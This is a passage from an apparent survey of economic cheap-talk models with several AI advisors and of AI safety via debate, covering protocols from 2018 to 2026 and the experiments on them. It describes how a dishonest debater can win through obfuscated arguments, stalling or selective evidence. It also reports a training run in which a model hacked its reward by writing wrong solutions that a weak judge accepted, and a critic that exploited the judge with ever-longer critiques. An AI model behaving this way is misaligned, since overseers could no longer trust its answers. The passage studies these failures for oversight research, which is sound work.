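In the earlier example, a cloud advisor with a bias of 0.1 reports 0.50 and a server advisor with a bias of −0.1 reports 0.45. The firm deters lying by spending 0.65. Now suppose each advisor errs 1% of the time, with every wrong number from 0 to 1 equally likely. Honest advisors will disagree about 2% of the time. When the firm hears 0.50 and 0.45, there is a 49.75% chance that the first is right, the same chance that the second is, and a 0.5% chance that both are wrong. Its best choice is to spend 0.475, and this would be true even if errors were one in a million. The threat to spend 0.65 is therefore no longer justified once errors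 are possible.

The cloud advisor can exploit this. If the right share is 0.45, the advisor wants 0.55, so it reports 0.65 and the firm splits the difference.

Acting on the lower report fails for the same reason. If two honest advisors report 0.30 and 0.33, either could be the one that erred, so the firm should spend 0.315, and an advisor can then gain by exaggerating. Battaglini proves that when the state is a single number, an equilibrium in which both advisors simply report that number cannot pass the test. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium can. The construction in the plane passes because reports there never contradict each other.

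### How close fallible advisors can get

In *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, Battaglini (2004) found that full revelation is never possible when experts' information is noisy, but that the shortfall shrinks toward zero as each expert's information becomes very precise or as the number of experts grows. The second result holds even if each expert remains poorly informed and all have significant, similar biases.

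In the second case, consulting more advisors makes each one less truthful. If a firm averaged ten honest reports, an advisor that wanted spending to be 0.1 higher would have to raise its own report by 1.0. The firm therefore can't just average the reports.

Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, need only two advisors. Their scheme gives each advisor a piece of the answer that is almost useless alone. A version of it works for the cloud question if each bias is at most 0.04 in either direction:

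- The first advisor reports the second decimal of the right share.
- The second advisor adds the first two decimals together and reports the last digit of the sum.

If the right share is between 0.37 and 0.38, the first advisor says 7 and the second says 0, the last digit of 3 + 7 = 10. The firm subtracts 7 from 10 to recover the 3, and spends 0.375.

If the first advisor said 6 instead, the firm would decode 0.46 and spend 0.465. If it said 8, the firm would spend 0.285. Any lie by one advisor moves spending by at least 0.09, so an advisor that wants to move it by 0.025 does better by telling the truth. This works only because the second advisor reports the sum. If it reported only the first decimal, the first advisor could raise spending in steps of 0.01. With exact information, the firm's loss is 0.0000083, a thousandth of what it would be with one advisor whose bias is 1/40.

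Every pair of digits occurs in normal use, so the firm can interpret any pair by Bayes' rule. With a 1% error rate, it is still 98% sure of the interval it decodes, and each advisor still does best by being honest. But a wrong digit can send spending almost anywhere, and the firm's loss rises to 0.0033, compared with 0.0023 if it let one of these advisors set the budget. With a 0.1% error rate, the firm loses less under the scheme (0.0003) than by delegating (0.0008).

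Ambrus and Lu prove that two advisors can come as close as desired to full revelation if errors are rare enough and the range of states is large enough relative to the advisors' biases. For biases of 0.1, the range from 0 to 1 is too short for any version of their scheme with equal intervals.

The scheme is also fragile if advisors are always slightly wrong instead of occasionally very wrong. Suppose the right share is 0.38, the first advisor sees 0.379 and the second sees 0.381. The first says 7, and the second says 1, the last digit of 3 + 8 = 11. The firm decodes 0.47. Advisors near a boundary would try to guess which side the other was on and adjust their reports, and those adjustments can spread until the scheme fails. Ambrus and Lu say they don't know in general how much advisors can reveal in a single round with errors of this kind.

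They find two ways round it. The first is to use a neutral mediator, who passes on the two reports if both could be honest. Otherwise the mediator sends the firm random reports, drawn so that a liar's expected loss is infinite. This requires an unlimited range of actions, so it can't work for a budget share. The second is to add another round of talk, which works when the range is large but limited, though for a narrower class of errors. The first advisor begins by announcing the boundaries between intervals, chosen so that everything the other advisor might have seen falls within a single interval.

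With many advisors, nearly full revelation is possible even when biases are large. Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as advisors are added. The biases can be comparable to the whole range and can have any sign. Each advisor needs only two messages, and the equilibrium still holds under the occasional large errors in Battaglini's test. Ten advisors with two messages each can produce 1,024 combinations, so coarse individual answers can combine into a precise joint one.

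### Equilibria that need no fine coordination

These constructions work for particular kinds of error. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, looks for equilibria in which everyone's original behaviour remains nearly optimal under every kind of sufficiently small error. Except for coincidental combinations of the parties' preferences, these equilibria all divide the range into intervals, and only one advisor changes its message at each boundary. The other advisor sends the same message on both sides, so it doesn't have to know exactly where the boundary is.

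In the uniform-quadratic model, the boundaries follow the 1982 rule. If the advisor that changes its message at a boundary has bias b, the interval above that boundary is 4b wider than the one below, or narrower if b is negative. With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, the best equilibrium of this kind has five intervals, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.96. The cloud advisor changes its message at the first and third boundaries, and the server advisor at the second and fourth. The firm's loss is 0.0142, slightly less than half the 0.0308 it would lose with one advisor.

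Lu proves that when advisors are biased in the same direction, only the least biased one is informative in the best such equilibrium. A firm with two cloud advisors whose biases are 1/40 and 1/9 therefore has a loss of 0.0083, the same as with the first advisor alone, rather than the zero expected under the lower-report rule.

Opposing biases hold up much better. If their sizes are b₁ and b₂, and the range is large by comparison, the loss approaches

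(2/3)(b₁ + b₂)²,

or less if the two sizes are in an exact whole-number ratio. This shrinks with the square of the bias, while the loss with one advisor shrinks only in proportion to it. For opposing biases of about 0.01, the formula gives about 0.0003, compared with 0.0033 for one advisor. Adding more advisors who are no less biased than these two can't make the widest interval even half as wide, so under Lu's test there is no path to full revelation through numbers.

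Lu's conclusion is much more pessimistic than Rubanov's, mainly because Lu's test is more demanding. Lu assumes that the parties know their errors are small but not what form they take. A firm with good evidence that its advisors are nearly always exactly right would have some reason to try a more delicate scheme.

### Small penalties for small differences

Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, use "robust" in another sense. Like Ambrus and Takahashi, they require the firm to respond only slightly to a small difference between the reports. The advisors in their model see the state exactly and nobody expects mistakes, but a small mistake would do little harm.

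The firm in this model faces limits on what it can do, and it doesn't know the size or exact direction of each advisor's bias. Meyer and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, full revelation is possible with small penalties whenever it is possible at all. Their "min rule" achieves it by extending the lower-report rule to several dimensions, so that the firm follows the lower report for each item. If one advisor reports 0.30 for cloud computing and 0.20 for security, and the other reports 0.32 and 0.19, the firm spends 0.30 and 0.19. The firm only has to know that neither advisor wants less of either item than is right, whereas Battaglini's construction would require it to know how each advisor's bias is split between the two items.

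Limits on spending can make the rule fail. Suppose the two items must together take at least 0.30 of the budget. The cloud advisor reports 0.20 for cloud computing and 0.10 for security, while the security advisor reports 0.10 for cloud computing and 0.20 for security. To deter a heavily biased advisor from lying, the firm has to hold cloud spending to 0.10 if the cloud advisor lied, and security spending to 0.10 if the security advisor did. The firm can't tell which of them lied, and doing both would bring the total to 0.20, below the minimum, so full revelation is impossible.

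Meyer and colleagues turn this into an easily checked condition. Roughly, at each smooth point on the edge of the allowed plans, some nearby allowed plan must be worse for both advisors. If the firm can deter small lies at these points, it can also deter large lies everywhere.

Robustness in this sense does not answer Battaglini's objection. The min rule limits the damage from errors that nobody expects, but a firm that knew its advisors were prone to errors would average 0.30 and 0.32 rather than choose 0.30. The digit scheme can survive rare errors that everyone expects, but an unexpected difference of 0.002 between the advisors led to an error of 0.095.

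### Advisors who agree on what to say

The lower-report rule gives two cloud advisors a reason to collude. If their biases are 1/40 and 1/9 and the right share is 0.30, both would gain by agreeing to report 0.325, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. A firm that expects this is in effect dealing with a single advisor whose bias is at least 1/40, because the second advisor no longer checks the first.

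Battaglini calls an equilibrium collusion-proof if, given how the firm responds, no other equilibrium between the advisors is better for one and no worse for the other. The lower-report rule fails this test. With squared losses, the construction in the plane passes because any agreement to lie would break down.

That protection disappears if the advisors can make binding agreements with each other. *Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) studies what a decision-maker can achieve by designing the rules when experts collude in what they disclose. Under fairly general conditions, full disclosure is possible if and only if no other outcome would be better for some experts and worse for none.

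In the cloud example, a cloud advisor and a server advisor meet this condition, because any move away from the right share hurts one of them. Two cloud advisors fail it because both want a larger cloud share. The cloud and security advisors from the two-item example also fail it. Each wants 0.2 more for its own item, and if spending on both items rose by 0.1, each advisor's loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.02.

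With squared losses and two advisors, the right plan meets the condition only if it lies on the straight line between their favourite plans, so their biases must point in exactly opposite directions. Battaglini's construction fails in that case. A third advisor can help. If it wanted 0.2 less of both items, the right plan would lie inside the triangle formed by the three favourite plans, and no change could please all three advisors.

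### Copies and models with the same blind spots

When a firm asks two copies of one AI model the same question, its advisors have the same information and the same bias. Sharing information has quite different effects from sharing a bias.

Shared information makes lies easier to catch. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) points out that contradictory reports prove someone is lying if the advisors' information is perfectly correlated, but comparing reports detects nothing if it is uncorrelated. In the paper's model, two experts with identical aims choose what to investigate before they report. In one example, the user initially gives one of two possible states a 45% probability, and the investigation moves this to 30% or 60%. If the reports conflict, the user acts on a probability of 40%, which is worse for the experts than honest reporting, whichever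 result they found. Both therefore run the same investigation and report it truthfully. But they choose the investigation that serves them best, which may not tell the user everything.

If two copies always make the same mistakes, Battaglini's objection no longer applies. Honest copies never disagree, so the firm can again treat disagreement as proof of a lie. The firm learns the copies' shared estimate, which may be wrong.

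The loss occurs even when both advisors are honest. In this table, each advisor is wrong 1% of the time, and a shared error means both see the same wrong number.

| Errors | Reports disagree | Both give the same wrong figure | Firm's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 2% | almost never | 0.0008 |
| Half of them shared | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0012 |
| All shared | never | 1% | 0.0017 |

The loss in the last row equals the firm's loss with one honest advisor. As the advisors' errors overlap more, they agree more often, but their agreement is less informative.

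Adding advisors doesn't remove an error they share. If ten honest reports each have a typical error of 0.10, averaging them cuts the error to 0.032 when the errors are independent, but only to 0.074 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the error would still be 0.071 with unlimited advisors. Lukyanov (2025), in *Social Learning from Experts with Uncertain Precision*, likewise finds that shared shocks slow learning, and that the best weights on the experts take the overlap into account. The claim that many noisy advisors will reveal nearly everything is therefore false if they share an error, because even knowing exactly what they all saw would not reveal the state.

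Several other results still hold when the advisors' errors are correlated. Ambrus and Lu say that their results for rare errors extend to any correlation between the advisors' wrong numbers, and Lu's results don't require independent errors either. The theorems about perfectly informed advisors already assume that both advisors know the same thing.

Copies of an advisor share its bias, so they can't supply the opposing biases that the best one-number results depend on, or the biases in different directions that the construction in the plane needs. The lower-report rule allows identical biases, but copies may undermine it without agreeing to. If both copies report the state plus their bias, as the language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues mostly did, the lower report is as exaggerated as the higher one.

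Switching to another company's model replaces one maker's interest with another's but may not remove a bias that models share, such as the preference for Google and Amazon services reported in *The Invisible Hand*. Catal and colleagues corrected for popularity in a way that removes any bias shared by all the models, so their figures don't show how large that bias is. Neither study gives a value for b.

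A common tilt adds to every advisor's bias. If two makers' interests alone would produce biases of 0.1 and −0.1, a common tilt of 0.2 towards cloud computing would make them 0.3 and 0.1. A firm that consulted the rival maker's advisor for an opposing view would then have two advisors biased in the same direction. Under Lu's test, the firm's lowest possible loss would rise from 0.0142 to 0.0308, the same as if it had asked only the less biased advisor.

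## Debate between AI systems, 2018 to 2026

A firm that consults two providers has to accept their biases, but a developer who trains two AI systems can choose what to reward them for. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed rewarding them only for winning an argument. The two systems get the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system loses whatever the other gains.

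Making debate zero-sum removes one problem with advisors that share a bias. Two cloud sellers' AI advisors could both gain by agreeing to exaggerate, but no agreement can raise both debaters' chances of winning. This holds only if training has replaced any other aims the systems had. If both debaters also gained from selling cloud computing, the game would no longer be zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objections and replies until they reach a point the judge can settle, without covering everything about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say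 that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### A judge who can't check anything

Suppose the firm asks whether a workload belongs in the cloud or on its own servers, and assigns one system to argue for each answer. The judge can't check any statement and knows nothing else about the workload. Suppose also that the judge still chooses winners in a way that tracks the truth, so that when both sides argue as well as they can, the cloud side wins 80% of the time if the cloud is the right answer and 30% of the time if it isn't.

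When the cloud is right, the cloud side must have a way of arguing that wins at least 80% of the time whatever its opponent says, because the opponent is already doing all it can to win. The cloud side can argue the same way when the cloud is wrong. Its opponent has the same replies available and the judge reacts to the words as before, so the cloud side again wins at least 80% of the time, which rules out the 30% figure.

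The available statements and the payoffs don't depend on the truth, so the debaters play the same game in every state. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium (the value of the game). The cloud side therefore has the same chance of winning, v, whether or not the cloud is right. If the two answers are equally likely, the judge picks the right one with probability v/2 + (1 − v)/2, which is always one half. Adding rounds or giving the debaters better information doesn't change this.

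The opposing advisors in the one-number models could reveal a great deal because what each wanted still depended on the right share. Debaters that care only about winning are more like the extremists who convey nothing when they speak in turn. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) covers a case in between, in which a decision maker chooses between two options and two opposed senders each switch sides at some threshold. With cheap talk, the decision maker can learn at most whether the state lies between the two thresholds, where the senders disagree. If it does, the decision maker can't learn which option is right. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) adds that a second cheap-talk sender never guarantees an improvement, because there is always an equilibrium in which the decision maker ignores that sender.

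Both papers find that competition works differently when a false report lowers the payoff of the side making it. The argument above then no longer applies, because the payoffs depend on the truth. It also fails if the truth limits what each side can show, or if the judge can look something up. Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that debate needs some such connection to the truth, remarking that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

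### Evidence that one side wants to show

Economists had studied competition between parties with checkable evidence long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether such parties will reveal everything relevant when they have a stake in the decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result as saying that competition leads to full revelation if, in every possible state of the world, at least one party wants that state to be known.

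Suppose the right share to spend on cloud is 0.30, and a cloud seller and a server seller can each prove it but cannot forge a proof. If the firm is about to spend more than that, the server seller will produce the proof, and if it is about to spend less, the cloud seller will. The firm doesn't need to know either seller's bias or infer anything from silence. Two cloud sellers would not give the same protection, because neither would correct the firm if it was about to spend too much on cloud.

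Milgrom and Roberts also found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition. It can treat an advisor's failure to produce evidence as weakening the advisor's case, which forces the advisor to produce the evidence. If the decision maker is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not sufficient in general.

The judge in an AI debate usually can't take in a complete proof. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a judge with limited patience. In their model, the world consists of many separate facts, and both debaters know all of them. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing one fact at a time, up to N each. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. The judge can check one fact per debate. Kovařík and Carey argue that this is enough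 to deter false statements, since an opponent can point out a lie and the judge can test and punish it.

For example, suppose a workload can move to the cloud only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability 0.5. The judge initially gives the move a 0.125 probability of being possible. All three conditions hold, so the correct answer is 1. If each debater can reveal only one fact, the one arguing for the move reveals that one condition holds, and its opponent reveals something irrelevant. The judge's probability rises only to 0.25. Both debaters can foresee this, so they both answer 0.25 at the start, although they know the move is possible. The answer rises to 0.5 with two facts each and reaches 1 only with three.

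If a claim needs many conditions to hold and one fails, a single fact is enough to show the failure, and the debate gives the right answer immediately. The debate is therefore biased against such claims. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins whenever it depends on at most N facts, but that the error can be as large as possible when it depends on N + 1.

The error in this example depends on a naive judge, who updates correctly on each fact but doesn't ask why the debater chose it. A judge who reasoned like Milgrom and Roberts' sophisticated decision maker would notice that the opponent needed to show only one failed condition and didn't show any.

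Selective evidence can mislead this judge even when every fact is relevant. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that an answer is correct. Two facts in favour of the answer each multiply the odds by 4, and six facts against it each halve them. A judge who sees all eight facts gives the answer a 20% probability. If each side may reveal only two facts, the judge ends up at 80%, because the side in favour has shown all its evidence and the side against has shown only a third.

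A dishonest debater can also stall. It can point out an unlikely problem that one further fact would resolve, forcing its opponent to use a turn resolving it, and repeat this until the judge loses patience. Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple check for such failures, which is to swap the order in which the debaters speak. If the result changes much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### Checking one step of a long argument

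Real debaters can list facts, but they can also make broad claims that commit them to narrower ones. Kovařík and Carey describe a dispute over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat when the judge can look at only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which the judge then looks at. The judge cannot check the earlier claims, but they determine what the pixel's colour proves.

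Irving and colleagues showed how far this can go in principle. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, the first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then has to divide her 11 between 51 to 75 and 76 to 100. After at most seven steps, she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check whether that one number is prime.

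If both systems in such a debate argue optimally, a judge limited to a moderate amount of computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with moderate memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. A judge who examines a single system's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found.

The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and in a large problem, working that out may be as hard as answering the original question. In 2020, Beth Barnes called this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem.

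Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test shows that she is wrong, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Alice splits the numbers up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one claim is false, and her opponent, Bob, can't tell which. If he challenges one at random, he has a one in ten chance of picking the false one, and even if he does, Alice splits that interval into ten more. She will almost always win, even though both debaters know that she is wrong. Barnes found that arguments like this arose naturally in experiments.

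*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. If she makes a mistake, Bob points to it. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract. The honest side needs only moderate computing power and can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power. But many useful arguments would be impractically long if someone had to write out every step.

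### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes Bob's task. Alice still splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob now gives a probability for each one instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she says is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. They debate that sub-claim in the same way, and a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice earns a reward only if she correctly identifies the direction of an error, and the size of the reward depends on the size of the error.

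In the factoring example, Bob can say that one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. This fits his view that x is not prime. If Alice can't find the factor either, the interval she picks probably won't contain it, and Bob's probability will be off by only 0.1. If she splits that interval into ten and the same thing happens, his next probabilities will be off by only 0.01. Alice therefore earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

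But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many sub-claims a little. Alice needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true has ρ = 10. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has a ρ of about 4, however many studies there are.

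An honest argument succeeds only if it is stable and Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly. If her argument is false, Bob can win on average whether or not it is stable, so when the protocol fails, it rejects a good argument rather than accepting a bad one.

Bob needs only a moderate multiple of Alice's computing power, but the general bound on that multiple grows exponentially with q, the number of sub-claims in each step. It includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ, which is 1,536 for three sub-claims and more than ten billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly running Alice's, so Alice has to commit to a strategy before Bob responds (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The result holds only on average over the questions, so Alice might still get away with some false answers.

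An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and a co-author found and corrected the error, and Li and Xun went on to develop a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob check Alice's argument at random.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and says 66 of them do. If most papers don't support it, at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about one chance in four of picking a misreported one. The debate then continues on that paper. If Alice instead says only 50 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper could change the conclusion, and Bob would have one chance in 50 of finding it. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

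For more complicated arguments, Bob finds the best probabilities for choosing sub-claims by solving an optimisation problem. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false, so Alice can't defeat him by hiding a flaw. In the factoring example, her conclusion depends on every interval, so he can object that it is too sensitive.

If an argument has three levels and Bob has one chance in four of choosing a false sub-claim at each, a single debate catches a lie one time in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times catches it with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take nearly a million human judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better if the debaters can only query human judgement as a black box. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, any protocol that is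 right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol, meaning that each does best by being honest whatever the other does. This holds for every individual question, not just on average. Li and colleagues argue that training should find this kind of equilibrium more easily than one in which one debater has to respond to the other's particular strategy.

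| Protocol | What the judge must be able to check | What the debaters must be able to do | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | The end of one line of argument | Find the best reply at every point, with unlimited computing power | Best play in a zero-sum game |
| Kovařík and Carey, 2019 | One fact | Know every relevant fact | Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game |
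| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | A fixed number of steps | Write out and examine the full argument | The honest side wins against any opponent |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | The last sub-claim | Alice: answer every sub-claim and find a stable argument. Bob: estimate probabilities that Alice can't fault | Stackelberg, with Alice committing first |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | The last sub-claim, in many repeated debates | Alice: as in the row above. Bob: calculate how sensitive the argument is | Dominant strategies |

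Some of these problems may not require a second system. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, develops protocols that use a single system. According to Li and colleagues, one version works if errors in a small fraction of the human judgements can't change the result, a condition closely related to stability.

None of these protocols requires the judge to know b, although results in cheap talk depend heavily on it. But each needs a question that breaks down into parts a person can judge correctly. The question of the right cloud share might do so if the answer followed from invoices and test results, but not if it depended on a forecast that nobody could check.

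### Experiments with a hidden text

The 2018 proposal included one small experiment, with a computer program as the judge. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, which the debaters chose and could not misreport. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human participants. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story that the judge had not seen. In each debate, one argued for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong one. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, so the judge could rely on the quotations but on nothing else the debaters said.

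For comparison, other judges took part in consultancies, in which they questioned a single advisor assigned to defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy part-way through the study.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, while in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the advisor had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as debaters and advisors become more skilled. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, they found no difference between the two arrangements,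 possibly because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

Two studies in 2024 used language models as debaters and judges on a larger scale. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements. Kenton and colleagues found weaker and more mixed effects when the judge could see everything. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another result from 2024, in which judges became less accurate because they agreed more often with stronger consultants.

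These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of debate over ordinary advice. The researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time. If an advisor chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, a judge who always believed it would also be right 90% of the time.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

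*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for several types of judge, including language models given the beliefs of particular people. Every type of judge was more accurate with debate, by up to 19 percentage points. Accuracy was highest, at 78.5%, for simulated judges whose beliefs the debaters knew.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 human judges on little-known scientific and technical topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters or the single consultant. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

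Debate substantially improved the judges' accuracy, but they were choosing between two statements and ended up only modestly better than chance. They also started well below 50%, which left them more room to improve than the consultancy group had. Accuracy on a related subtopic that was not debated rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Combining several judges by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

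This experiment does not contradict the argument that uncheckable debate is useless, even though its debaters had no certified quotations. The argument concerns debaters that play as well as possible against a judge who has no information of their own. In the experiment, the judges could use their own knowledge to assess what they read, and the debaters were following instructions and had not been trained to win.

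Among AI judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for this kind of difference.

The tasks were programming and logic problems, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. The advisor defended its own answer, which avoids unfairly making it defend a wrong one. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge's score gives equal weight to success on right and wrong answers, and the last column shows how much the critic changed that score.

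| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

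The three large improvements were statistically significant and came mainly from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. The two small changes were not significant. The results depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge then checked the critic's objections. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since it was almost the same for the first two pairs.

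In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had joined in, and treated its disagreement as testimony. This roughly fits the zero-sum argument, because an objection that the judge doesn't check is just cheap talk. Because they studied only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis. They also found that letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

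These experiments all tested debate as a way to reach a judgement, whereas the 2018 proposal was mainly about training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

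Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% with training that rewarded correct answers directly. The gain from debate at the peak was small, but accuracy also stayed near the peak, which matters when nobody has an answer key to show when training should stop.

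The critic needed restrictions too. In early trials with no length limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made some objections harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers add restrictions of this kind.

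## Providers that compete by committing to how their models answer, 2011 to 2026

A company that releases a trained model has settled how the model will answer before any user asks a question. The company may therefore be able to commit to a way of answering, which cheap-talk advisors cannot do.

Goltsman and colleagues showed that an advisor with a constant bias would commit to telling the truth. A seller that wants the same decision whatever the facts would use commitment differently.

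### A rule that misleads

Suppose a firm asks whether a workload belongs in the cloud, and there is a 30% chance that it does. Without advice, the firm chooses its own servers and is right 70% of the time. The advisor's maker gains whenever the firm chooses the cloud. In cheap talk, the advisor would say "cloud" every time, so the firm would ignore it.

Now suppose the maker can release a model with a fixed and known rule. The model recommends the cloud whenever the cloud is right, and also in three sevenths of the cases where the cloud is wrong. It therefore recommends the cloud 60% of the time, and half of those recommendations are right. A firm that receives one can expect to do no worse by following it, and could expect to do better if false recommendations were slightly less frequent.

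| The model's rule | Firm chooses the cloud | Firm is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "cloud" | 0% | 70% |
| Tells the truth | 30% | 100% |
| Best rule for the seller | 60% | 70% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced this kind of model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). They observed that choosing a rule amounts to choosing a distribution of beliefs for the user, which must average to the user's original belief, here 30%. In this example, the firm ends up with a belief of 50% in six cases out of ten and 0% in the other four. The firm chooses the cloud only if its belief is at least 50%, so no rule can persuade it more than 60% of the time.

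### One seller and many questions

The firm gains nothing from the seller's best rule in this example. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) asked how much a user could gain with many yes-or-no questions in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. The user wants to answer as many questions correctly as possible, and the advisor wants the user to answer "yes" as often as possible.

Suppose the firm asks about ten workloads, each with a 30% chance of belonging in the cloud. Without advice, it gets seven right on average. Each workload it wrongly moves to the cloud leaves the firm with one fewer correct answer and gives the seller one more cloud decision. The firm's correct answers and the seller's cloud decisions therefore can't add up to more than 13 on average (the ten workloads plus the three that belong in the cloud).

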